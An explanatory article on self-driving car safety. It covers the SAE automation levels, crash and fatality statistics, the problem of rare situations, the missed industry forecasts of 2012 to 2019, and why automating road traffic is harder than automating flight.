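# Self-driving car safety: the missed forecasts for 2020 to 2025 and the problem of rare failures

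## What a self-driving car is and how its safety is counted

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software drive it for all or part of a trip. The US operator Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. This history comes from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Carmakers and officials in the 2010s forecast that fully self-driving cars would be common between 2020 and 2025, but they were wrong about the date. Today the public can use taxis with nobody at the wheel in a number of cities, and private cars that steer and brake themselves but whose owners must keep watching the road.

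People use the phrase "self-driving" for both, which causes much confusion about safety. SAE International, the engineering association that writes many of the car industry's standards, lists the phrase as a deprecated term. Its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts the technology into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. It defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. A system's level depends on how much of this task it performs, who has to respond when something fails, and whether the system works everywhere or only under stated conditions.

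### One commute at six levels

Suppose a woman's trip from a suburb to an office downtown includes fifteen miles of freeway. Halfway along that stretch, a road crew has closed the right lane with cones.

At Level 0 she does all the driving. She watches the road, sees the cones and merges left. Her car may have automatic emergency braking, which can brake hard if the car ahead stops, but SAE does not count such a momentary intervention as driving automation.

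At Level 1 the car controls either the steering or the speed, but not both. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. With adaptive cruise control, the driver still steers, watches the road, and deals with the cones.

Level 2 systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both now on sale, handle steering and speed together. This level is commonly called driver assistance, although SAE reserves that name for Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". On a quiet stretch the woman may feel that she has nothing to do. She still has to watch the road at all times, because the system recognises only some of the things that can happen on it and may hold its lane straight towards the cones. If it does, she must brake or steer at once, perhaps without warning. SAE assigns roles by the design of the system and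 not by what people do, so a driver who reads her phone at Level 2 is neglecting her role but is still the driver.

At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task, including watching the road, under limited conditions such as a freeway traffic jam. The driver may look away from the road. When the system cannot handle something, such as traffic cones, it alerts the driver and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The driver is expected to resume control, which is called the takeover. The driver must also react to an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds. IIHS describes cars with Level 3 systems as very rare.

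At Level 4 she is a passenger. The system drives and handles its own failures, as long as it stays within the conditions its designers set. It has to find a way past the cones or stop the car safely, without relying on her for either. The car could be a taxi that drives the whole trip, or her own car with a feature that works only on freeways, in which case she drives to the on-ramp and from the exit.

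A Level 5 system could make this trip, or any other, on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage.

At Level 3, the car takes over the job of watching the road from the person, and at Level 4 it also becomes responsible for responding when something goes wrong. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes trips on which a person may have to drive "to maintain safety" from trips on which they may have to drive only to reach their destination, which is roughly the difference between Levels 3 and 4. The levels describe a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on a city street and later at Level 3 in a traffic jam. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5.

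### Operating domain, remote help and the safe stop

A system's operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standards) is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, which can include places, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a feature that works only on freeways without junctions, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

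In practice, the edge of a domain is less clear than the definition suggests. Rain may start, or lane markings may fade for a hundred yards. A system may get through a short gap in the markings by using a digital map or following the car ahead, but it has to disengage if the gap continues.

Operators widen their domains in steps. For its planned German launch, Waymo starts by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Where Waymo already runs, it can expand quickly. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reported that the company was adding all of that area within a week. A crash rate describes the roads where the fleet drove, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence about safety on freeways.

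Driverless operation means driving on public roads with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Waymo calls miles driven this way "rider-only" miles. The distinction matters because companies also run the same cars with a trained person at the wheel, who may prevent crashes that the software alone would not have avoided.

When a driverless car meets a situation its system cannot manage, staff elsewhere give it advice, which is called remote assistance. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks. The automated system keeps driving in both cases. If a person steers and brakes the car over a wireless link, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation.

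When a trip cannot continue, the car should come to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. SAE calls this a "minimal risk condition". A Level 4 system must be able to reach it without human help, so the car needs backups that can bring it to a stop if the main power supply or a computing module fails. The car may be able to switch on its hazard lights, leave the traffic lanes, park on the shoulder and call for help, or it may only be able to stop in its lane, where other drivers have to avoid it. The risk is "minimal" relative to what the car can still do, and it may not be small.

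### How the car drives

Companies build their software differently, but all of it has to do four jobs many times a second. The first is perception, in which software turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the surroundings, including lanes, signals, a cyclist or a parked van. It usually checks that picture against a stored map. The second is prediction, which estimates where each moving thing could be over the next few seconds. For example, the software may predict that the cyclist will probably swing out to get round the van. The third is planning, which selects a path and a speed that leave room for the likely movements and, ideally, for some unlikely ones. The fourth is control, which converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. A mistake in one job affects the later ones. If the perception software labels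 a row of cones as roadside clutter, the planning software will plan a path into the closed lane. Some developers now train one large neural network to do several of these jobs together, which makes it harder to tell where a mistake arose.

### Counting crashes and deaths

The usual measure of safety is the crash rate, the number of crashes per million miles driven. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

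Human drivers in the United States generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, typically about $1,000. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Companies with automated cars have had to report far more, including, until a rule change in 2025, a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. Comparing the reported crashes directly would therefore make automated cars look worse than they are.

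IIHS researchers dealt with this by counting only police-reportable crashes, meaning those serious enough that a person would normally report them. They had to judge each case from its description. They counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but didn't treat a complaint of pain as sufficient if the person then left the scene. Of the 736 public-road crashes they examined, all with the automation engaged, only 22% qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate in the same places. That puts the human rate at about 4 per million miles, or one every 250,000 miles.

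Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. An empty car can injure a pedestrian but has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. This difference alone may explain some of the gap in injuries per mile between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones.

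Deaths are so much rarer that statisticians count them per 100 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, published its latest estimate on 10 November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. It estimated that 16,750 people died on US roads from January to June, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. The figure includes pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in vehicles.

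That rate, which includes drunk and drowsy drivers, equals one death for every 98 million miles. By this measure, human drivers are very hard to beat. At an average of 30 miles per hour, driving 98 million miles takes about 3.3 million hours, or some 370 years nonstop. At 50 miles per hour, it takes about 2 million hours. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 8,000 years to cover the distance.

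The half-year figure probably makes 2026 look slightly safer than it will turn out to be, because the second half of the year tends to be deadlier. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths for all of 2025 and a rate of 1.10, or one death per 91 million miles. The recent peak was 1.38, in 2021. The rate varies much more between places than between years. In the first quarter of 2026 the estimated rate was 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.55 in Arizona. A fair human benchmark, the human crash rate against which an automated fleet is compared, therefore has to come from comparable roads rather than the national average.

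### The long tail

The long tail is the very large set of driving situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of the risk. For example, a police officer may stand in a junction with one hand raised while the traffic light is green. Every driver knows to stop, but few meet this situation in a given month. Fewer still meet its variants, such as an officer in a rain cape at night, a firefighter waving cars past a hose, or a volunteer holding up traffic for a funeral. Nobody could write out a complete list of these situations.

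A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still be dangerous in rare situations. Suppose, for example, that its cars have one police-reportable crash per million miles in ordinary driving, compared with four for human drivers. Suppose they also crash every time they meet an odd situation that occurs once in 10 million miles. This raises the fleet's crash rate only from 1.0 to 1.1 per million miles, still more than 70% below the human rate. But if one in ten of those extra crashes kills somebody, that situation alone causes one death per 100 million miles, about the same as the human death rate across all driving. The problem might not show up in the fleet's death rate for a long time, because over 50 million miles the cars would meet the situation about five times, more likely than not without a death.

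Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". At the time, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The department's finding and Waymo's figure can both be right. The company reported no collision or injury on Route 101, so the incident there did not add to its crash rate.

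### Driverless service in December 2026

Waymo was in 14 cities in early September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and in 15 metropolitan areas by mid-November, according to Potter. It has paused freeway trips everywhere but continues to run on surface streets. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week. Its US rival Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, a model with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. The regulator opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified them, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

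China's largest operator is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. Its rivals include WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, but that number includes cities where it only runs tests, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Baidu's quarterly results, lists fully driverless service in Shenzhen and Dubai and road tests in London and Hong Kong. No company has a Level 5 car. Every driverless service runs inside an operating domain, and its safety record covers only driving there.

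## The forecasts of the 2010s and how they turned out

Most of the well-known forecasts date from 2012 to 2019 and named a year between 2017 and 2021. One of the first came from Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, who said in September 2012 that "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience self-driving cars (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He was speaking at the company's headquarters, where Jerry Brown, then governor of California, had arrived in a self-driving Toyota Prius to sign a law allowing tests on public roads. Google's cars had already logged more than 300,000 miles in the state, according to *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012).

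The carmaker Nissan (2013) followed with a promise of several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" by 2020, at realistic prices, but did not say how much of the driving they would do. In December 2015 Baidu said it would put self-driving cars on the roads within three years and mass-produce them within five, according to China Daily's *Baidu 'self-driving' cars to hit roads in 3 yrs* (2015). Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015) adds that the three-year target was for rides by the public.

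A week later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, forecast "complete autonomy in approximately two years". He meant a car that could drive on any road, in any conditions, and be less likely than a person to have an accident. Korosec (2015) also reported in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* that Google hoped to commercialise its driverless car by 2020.

The boldest forecasts came in 2016. Ford announced a "high-volume" Level 4 vehicle for ride services in 2021 (press release reprinted in Electrek, 2016). The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, and individuals would have to wait several more years to buy one (Alexander, 2016, *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future*). Zimmer, a co-founder of the US ride-hailing company Lyft, went further in *The Third Transportation Revolution*. He predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides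 within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. Musk aimed to have a car drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" (quoted in Inverse). Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, expected "autonomous vehicles in operation across the country" by 2021 (Rozsa, 2016, *"The Jetsons" comes to life*).

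General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would launch fleets of driverless taxis in several dense cities in 2019, as Sage and Lienert (2017) reported for Reuters. Auto Service World's *GM eyes 2019 for autonomous vehicles* says the taxis would have no human backup driver. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes Musk's April 2019 promise of more than a million Tesla robotaxis "next year for sure".

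Two forecasts were more cautious. KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), written for the UK's Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, gave a percentage for each year. It forecast that UK factories would build no Level 4 or 5 cars until 2025, when they would make up 4% of production. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, according to Gizmodo Australia.

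These promises set four different tests: a working demonstration, a public service in a limited area, sale to private buyers, and driving anywhere.

| Forecast | Promise | Level stated | Due | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Brin), Sept 2012 | People can experience self-driving cars | None | 2017 | Limited area | Late: public driverless taxis from October 2020 |
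| Nissan, Aug 2013 | Several affordable "Autonomous Drive" models | None | 2020 | Private sale | Unmet: Nissan's systems on sale are Level 2 |
| KPMG for SMMT, March 2015 | 4% of UK car production | 4 or 5 | 2025 | Private sale | Unmet |
| Baidu, Dec 2015 | Public rides, then mass production | None | 2018 and 2020 | Limited area | Late: public rides with safety staff from 2020, driverless from 2022 |
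| Google, Dec 2015 | Commercial launch | Fully driverless | 2020 | Limited area | Met, in one metropolitan area |
| Tesla (Musk), Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy, safer than a person | 4, on an older scale | End of 2017 | Anywhere | Unmet |
| Ford, Aug 2016 | High-volume vehicle for ride services | 4 | 2021 | Limited area | Unmet |
| Lyft (Zimmer), 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless; private cars nearly gone from big US cities | "Fully autonomous" | 2021 and 2025 | Limited area, at huge scale | Both unmet |
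| Tesla (Musk), Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | 5 | End of 2017 | Demonstration | Missed |
| US government (Foxx), Nov 2016 | Vehicles in operation across the country | None | 2021 | Limited areas, nationwide | Late: one metropolitan area in 2021, more than 15 now |
| Honda, 2017 | A car on the market | 3 | 2020 | Private sale | Three months late |
| GM, Nov 2017 | Driverless taxi fleets in several dense cities | No backup driver | 2019 | Limited area | Late: public rides from 2022, closed in 2024 |
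| Tesla (Musk), April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | No driver | 2020 | Limited area, at huge scale | Unmet: first taxi rides in 2025 |

### How the promises fared on each test

A demonstration is the easiest of the four, because the company picks the route, the day and the weather and can try again until it works. Google managed one in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel. Tesla did not make its cross-country drive by the deadline. Such a drive would have proved little, since Musk wrote in 2019 that the company "could have gamed" it the year before.

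The forecasts were most accurate about public service in a limited area. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened its Phoenix service to the public in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had suggested but still within the year Google had forecast in 2015. Baidu and GM's subsidiary Cruise were running driverless taxis for the public by 2022. Tesla did not start a taxi service until 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

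Forecasts of scale were much less accurate. Lyft forecast in its slides that there would be a billion autonomous rides a year by 2025. In September 2026, Waymo was providing about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California, which is about 19 million a year, or 2% of Lyft's forecast.

Self-driving cars are only now coming within reach of private buyers. Tesla opened orders for its Cybercab to selected customers in November 2026, at $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month, with deliveries to begin in Austin in December. Potter, in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, reports that the car drives itself only where Tesla already runs its taxi service, in parts of Texas and Florida. It has no wheel or pedals, so an owner cannot drive it manually outside those areas. Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, also found that owners may have little control over how they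 use the car. These limits make the Cybercab a different product from the self-driving car that a buyer in 2016 might have expected to own by 2021.

No company has passed the last test, driving anywhere. Musk's December 2015 forecast is nine years overdue by this standard.

### Why so many dates were too early

One common explanation for the forecasts starts with a series of races that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best entrant covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar 132-mile course. In 2007 six completed an urban course at a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Google then hired some of the leading engineers, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the winning team in 2005, and Chris Urmson, a leader of the team that won in 2007.

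In under four years, the vehicles in DARPA's races went from covering seven miles of desert to driving in city traffic, which gave observers some reason to expect the rest to come quickly. However, the urban course had no pedestrians or cyclists, and DARPA could stop the vehicles if something went wrong. The races probably explain some of Google's confidence, but they do little to explain the rush of forecasts in 2015 and 2016, which began eight years after the last race.

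Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, fits that timing better. In 2012 it cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%, and by 2015 the best entry's error rate was below 4%. Fortune (2016) reported that Wang Jing, a Baidu executive, expected the company's expertise in artificial intelligence to help it mass-produce self-driving cars within five years. Musk's dates came closer as the technique improved. In September 2014 he predicted full autonomy in five or six years, in October 2015 he predicted it in three years, and that December he predicted it in two.

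Electrek (2015) quotes Musk telling a Stanford audience that forecasts "coming closer in" were one way to measure the acceleration of progress. But a forecast mostly reflects the confidence of the person making it. After 2016, his forecast date slipped by about a year every year, which by his own measure meant that progress had slowed. In December 2020 he was "extremely confident" of Level 5 in 2021, and in 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD", a reference to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its driver assistance.

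Musk knew about rare situations. In the same 2015 interview he told Korosec that "demoware is easy; production software is hard" and spoke of billions of "corner cases", his term for problems outside normal conditions. He thought that recognising signs and pedestrians was fairly easy and that anticipating unpredictable behaviour was the hard part. All of this has held up well, but he was wrong about how long the hard part would take, which he put at "thousands of people for two years".

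GM made the same sort of error more explicitly. Its president, Dan Ammann, said the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. The rate did not continue, and Cruise postponed its launch in July 2019. Progress is fast while engineers work through common situations, but it slows when each remaining problem turns up only once in many thousands of miles. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, from 2019, quotes Nick Rogers, head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, who thought the industry could get 80% of the way "very, very quickly" and that the rest would take longer. Of all the explanations for the missed forecasts, extrapolation has the most direct support, because Ammann stated it as his method.

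Confusion about levels made matters worse, though mainly for the public. Musk's "level 4" in 2015 was the top of an older scale from the US regulator, which ran from 0 to 4. Eight months later, Ford promised Level 4 on the SAE scale, where such a car may work only in one district. News reports called both "self-driving cars". By 2019 Ford's partner Argo AI was explaining that the 2021 car would operate in one area of a city, with a limited top speed, and would not be for sale. Nissan's 2013 announcement was even vaguer. Its demonstration car could keep or change lanes on a highway and avoid collisions, but a reader could take "Autonomous Drive" to mean that or far more. In January 2016 Carlos Ghosn, then Nissan's chief executive, said the company could make a fully self-driving car by 2020, according to Fortune (2016). Loose terms can explain why buyers expected too much, but Ford defined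 its product carefully and still failed to deliver it.

The companies making these forecasts also had money at stake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* counted nearly three dozen companies working on the technology in August 2016, and BMW and Volvo had also named 2021. GM gave its forecast at an investor meeting, where Ammann said that one self-driving car might bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with the roughly $30,000 GM then collected for an average vehicle. Musk also forecast a million robotaxis at an investor event. He said there that owners could earn $30,000 a year by renting out their cars, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019). Ford announced its 2021 date together with a plan to double its Silicon Valley staff. Zimmer argued in his essay that passengers would prefer Lyft's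 fleet to Musk's proposed network of private cars.

Most of the carmakers interviewed for KPMG's report in early 2015 expected fully autonomous technology only after 2025. Markus Rothoff, head of autonomous driving at Volvo, said that current technology could not deal with "the randomness of the environment such as children or wildlife". The next year, Volvo was among the companies with a 2021 date. None of this proves that anyone exaggerated on purpose. Opinions may have changed honestly as image recognition improved, and Volvo's target was narrower than a car that drives everywhere. But companies that avoided publicity made fewer such promises. The Next Web's *The first self-driving car by 2020* (2019) names two, Nuro and Aurora, that were developing their systems without committing to bold launch dates. It also argues that a promise was useful even if the company missed it, because it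 drew attention and made the company look like the leader.

Ghosn and Musk both expected regulators to be slower than developers, but the record contradicts them. Musk allowed at least a year for approval after the technology was ready. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017, eight years before Tesla began carrying taxi passengers there.

### The sceptics and the surveys

Some experts said at the time that the dates were wrong. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said of Level 5 that "we are not even close" (quoted in Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars*). In the same speech he said that several manufacturers would probably have Level 4 cars in specific places within a decade. Nearly ten years later, both statements look right.

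Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation (Level 5) would not arrive until 2075. He was right that they were far off in the 2010s, but that is only weak evidence for the 2075 date, which can't be checked yet.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published a list of predictions with specific dates on 1 January 2018. He expected the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021. Waymo's Phoenix service started about three months before 2021. He also expected no service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo's taxis in San Francisco already come close to this, so the forecast looks several years too pessimistic.

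By 2019 and 2020 parts of the industry and press had become too pessimistic. Autocar suggested in 2019 that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone outside Phoenix, but San Francisco had them within three years. AM Online, a British motor-trade site, wrote in 2020 that the industry seemed no closer than five years earlier, although Waymo opened to the public that year. It quoted Volkswagen as seeing no Level 4 or 5 cars "in any practical timescale". It also reported a view in the industry that the step through Level 3 was a "logical impossibility", because a distracted driver could not resume control in time. The worry about distracted drivers was a reasonable safety concern, but it did not stop Honda from putting a Level 3 car on the market in March 2021.

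Surveys and interviews gave later dates than the headlines did. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various tasks. The median date for driving a truck was 2027, six years after Ford's and Foxx's target for cars. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed industry leaders in 2021 and again in 2023. In the second survey they expected robotaxis at large scale by 2030. Their dates for different kinds of automation had slipped by two to three years on average in the two years between the surveys, so the expected wait had not shortened. McKinsey had also made one of the better forecasts of the period in 2017, when, according to Gizmodo Australia, it wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear in specific areas within five years, and that validating them could take years because of uncommon situations.

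### The companies that left and the ones that stayed

Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, said in 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". That November the head of Daimler spoke of a "reality check". Companies soon began to give up their self-driving units. Uber agreed in December 2020 to hand its unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora. In 2021, the year when driverless cars had been forecast to provide most of its rides, Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million.

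Argo AI closed in October 2022, when its main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said it would concentrate on driver assistance because profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. GM's Cruise lasted longest. It carried paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver from 2022, but lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. It cited the time and money needed to expand in a crowded market.

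Waymo was already running a driverless service when Uber sold its unit, and it was operating in several cities when GM gave up, so these closures don't prove that the technology had failed. The companies that left had found that a working service in one city would cost billions before it earned a profit. Waymo could keep going because Alphabet (Google's parent company) and outside investors continued to fund it. The forecasts were wrong about cost as well as time, and which companies remained depended on whether they could keep funding the work.

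Tesla also stayed, with a different approach that relies mainly on cameras. According to Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, the Cybercab joined the Austin fleet on schedule in September 2026, which is unusual in Tesla's record on autonomy. By 19 November the model was also in Dallas. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, lists six more cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla carries passengers in its Model Y, and notes that its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have supervising drivers. 弯道实验室 (2026), in the Chinese-language column *特斯拉Cybercab现在只能在限定区域跑，什么时候能全域开？*, puts Tesla's unsupervised distance at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Waymo had passed 50 million driverless miles well before then.

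### Forecasts now on record

According to the same column, Tesla's head of AI expects private owners to be able to add their Cybercabs to the taxi fleet in about the second quarter of 2027, which would fulfil part of Musk's 2019 promise seven years late. It also reports that Tesla plans to start building the car in Germany in 2029, with capacity for up to a million a year. The production date is little guide to when German authorities will let the cars drive without supervision. Musk's plan for two million Cybercabs in the United States has no date, and Kothari advises scepticism about the number. In September 2026, the US regulator estimated the number of Cybercabs at 1,000.

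Forecasters outside the companies specify more carefully which kind of car they mean. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that Level 4 cars could make up about 2.5% of new car sales in 2030. S&P Global Mobility said in 2023 that cars able to do everything a human driver can would probably not reach the public until after 2035. KPMG's older forecast for the UK put Level 4 and 5 cars at 7% of the country's production in 2026 and 25% in 2030. SMMT's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* linked the 2030 figure to preventing more than 25,000 serious accidents. British factories are still not mass-producing such cars, so production will almost certainly fall short of the 2030 forecast.

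## Why open traffic is harder to automate than flight

Airliners were flying most of each trip on autopilot decades before the forecasts of the 2010s, and by the early 1970s some jumbo jets could land themselves in fog. Cars have taken much longer to automate because an autopilot has a narrower task. It keeps an aircraft on a path that people have chosen and cleared, while a self-driving car has to choose its own path among other road users.

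### What an autopilot does

The crew set a heading, an altitude, a speed or a whole route. The autopilot compares these settings with the aircraft's instruments many times a second and moves the control surfaces to remove any difference. To land, it follows two radio beams from the runway, one marking the centre line and the other the angle of descent, and raises the nose at a height measured by a radio altimeter. Automatic landing works only where both the runway and the aircraft have the right equipment.

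An airliner's autopilot does not detect a fuel truck stopped on the runway, so a controller or a pilot has to notice it. A self-driving car's software handles perception, prediction, planning and control. An autopilot handles control and a little of the planning, and people do the rest. The SAE levels cover only road vehicles, but an airliner on autopilot has most in common with a Level 2 car, because the crew must keep monitoring it. Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor quoted in USC Viterbi's *When Robots Take the Wheel* (2018), warned that pilots may not be prepared to take the controls when something unexpected happens.

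### Strangers a few metres apart

Air traffic controllers usually keep airliners at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or three to five nautical miles apart horizontally (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). Cars travelling in opposite directions on a two-lane road pass perhaps two metres apart. The aviation site AVweb's *Autopilots* lists this lack of structured separation among the main reasons driving is more complex to automate.

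Controllers also know where each airliner is going from the flight plan its crew filed. If separation fails, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) serves as a backup. A booklet by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, explains how it works. Each aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals from other aircraft and the ground. TCAS signals nearby transponders about once a second and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and, usually, altitude. If two equipped aircraft are on course to meet, their systems coordinate by radio which will climb and which will descend.

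All of this depends on cooperation. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. In the 1950s and 1960s engineers tried to design systems that needed nothing from the other aircraft, but according to the FAA these proved impractical, partly because two aircraft cannot reliably coordinate escape manoeuvres without a radio link.

A self-driving car doesn't have that link. Pedestrians, cyclists and most drivers transmit nothing about their plans, so the car has to detect them with its own sensors and guess what they will do next. It also has to detect obstacles such as a mattress that has fallen off a van. Cameras, lidar and modern computers make this far more practical than it was in 1960, but the car still has to guess whether a woman at the kerb who looks up from her phone is about to cross or only checking for her bus.

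A self-driving car also has more to keep track of than an aircraft. The designers of TCAS planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, the densest traffic they expected over the following 20 years. A busy city junction can have more road users than that within 50 metres.

### The time budget

TCAS estimates the time until two aircraft are nearest each other by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. The first alert, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, comes 20 to 48 seconds before that point. The second, an instruction to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, comes 15 to 35 seconds before it. Both alerts come earlier at high altitude, and TCAS does not issue the second near the ground.

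The same calculation applies to cars. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 26.8 metres a second, so two cars driving towards each other at that speed approach at 53.6 metres a second. If they start 100 metres apart, they meet in about 1.9 seconds.

| Encounter | Closing speed | Distance apart | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jets head-on at high altitude, first alert | 900 knots | 12 nautical miles | 48 s |
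| The same jets, instruction to climb or descend | 900 knots | 8.75 nautical miles | 35 s |
| Two slower aircraft about 2,000 feet up, instruction to climb or descend | 300 knots | 1.25 nautical miles | 15 s |
| Two cars head-on at 60 mph each | 120 mph | 100 metres | 1.9 s |
| A car at 30 mph and a child who steps into the road | 30 mph | 15 metres | 1.1 s |

Braking gives only a little extra time. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 48 metres to brake to a stop from 60 miles per hour. If both cars brake hard at the same instant, they stop about four metres apart. If one brakes half a second late, it travels another 13 metres first and they collide.

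A car also could not simply adopt the warning times used in aviation. An alarm that gave 15 seconds' notice would sound when the cars were half a mile apart, and it would sound for every oncoming car on a two-lane road. Almost all of those cars stay on their own side, so the software has to pick out the rare one that is drifting across the line, perhaps from a small change in its angle, without braking for the others. Aviation once had a milder version of this problem. Around 1970, the FAA and the airlines turned down several collision-avoidance designs because they would have set off so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them.

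Shortage of time matters most when a person is the backup. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (2016) contrasts pilots with drivers in his summary of *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, which he wrote with Steve Casner and Ed Hutchins. Highly trained pilots can take minutes to work out what has gone wrong, and at cruising altitude, five or six miles up, they usually have that long. Drivers have much less training and may have only a fraction of a second. Norman estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand a problem, and a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 900 feet in ten seconds.

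This is a strong objection to relying on a driver at Levels 2 and 3, but a weaker one against Level 4, where software can begin braking well within a second. The software still has to be right the first time, because a remote assistant cannot look through the cameras and reply in 1.9 seconds.

### Pilots, drivers and upkeep

Airline pilots regularly practise engine failures and other emergencies in simulators. Most drivers pass one test, often as teenagers, and never rehearse an emergency again. Bauranov (2026) writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the United States has about 240 million licensed drivers, and he considers it unrealistic to apply aviation's safety system to all of them.

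Aircraft equipment is also maintained more strictly than car equipment. An airliner has two or three of each critical system, and mechanics inspect them on a schedule that the manufacturer must justify to the regulator. An aircraft with a broken part may fly only if an approved list allows it, sometimes for a limited time. A private car may go a year between services and be driven with mud on a camera or a badly repaired bumper in front of a radar.

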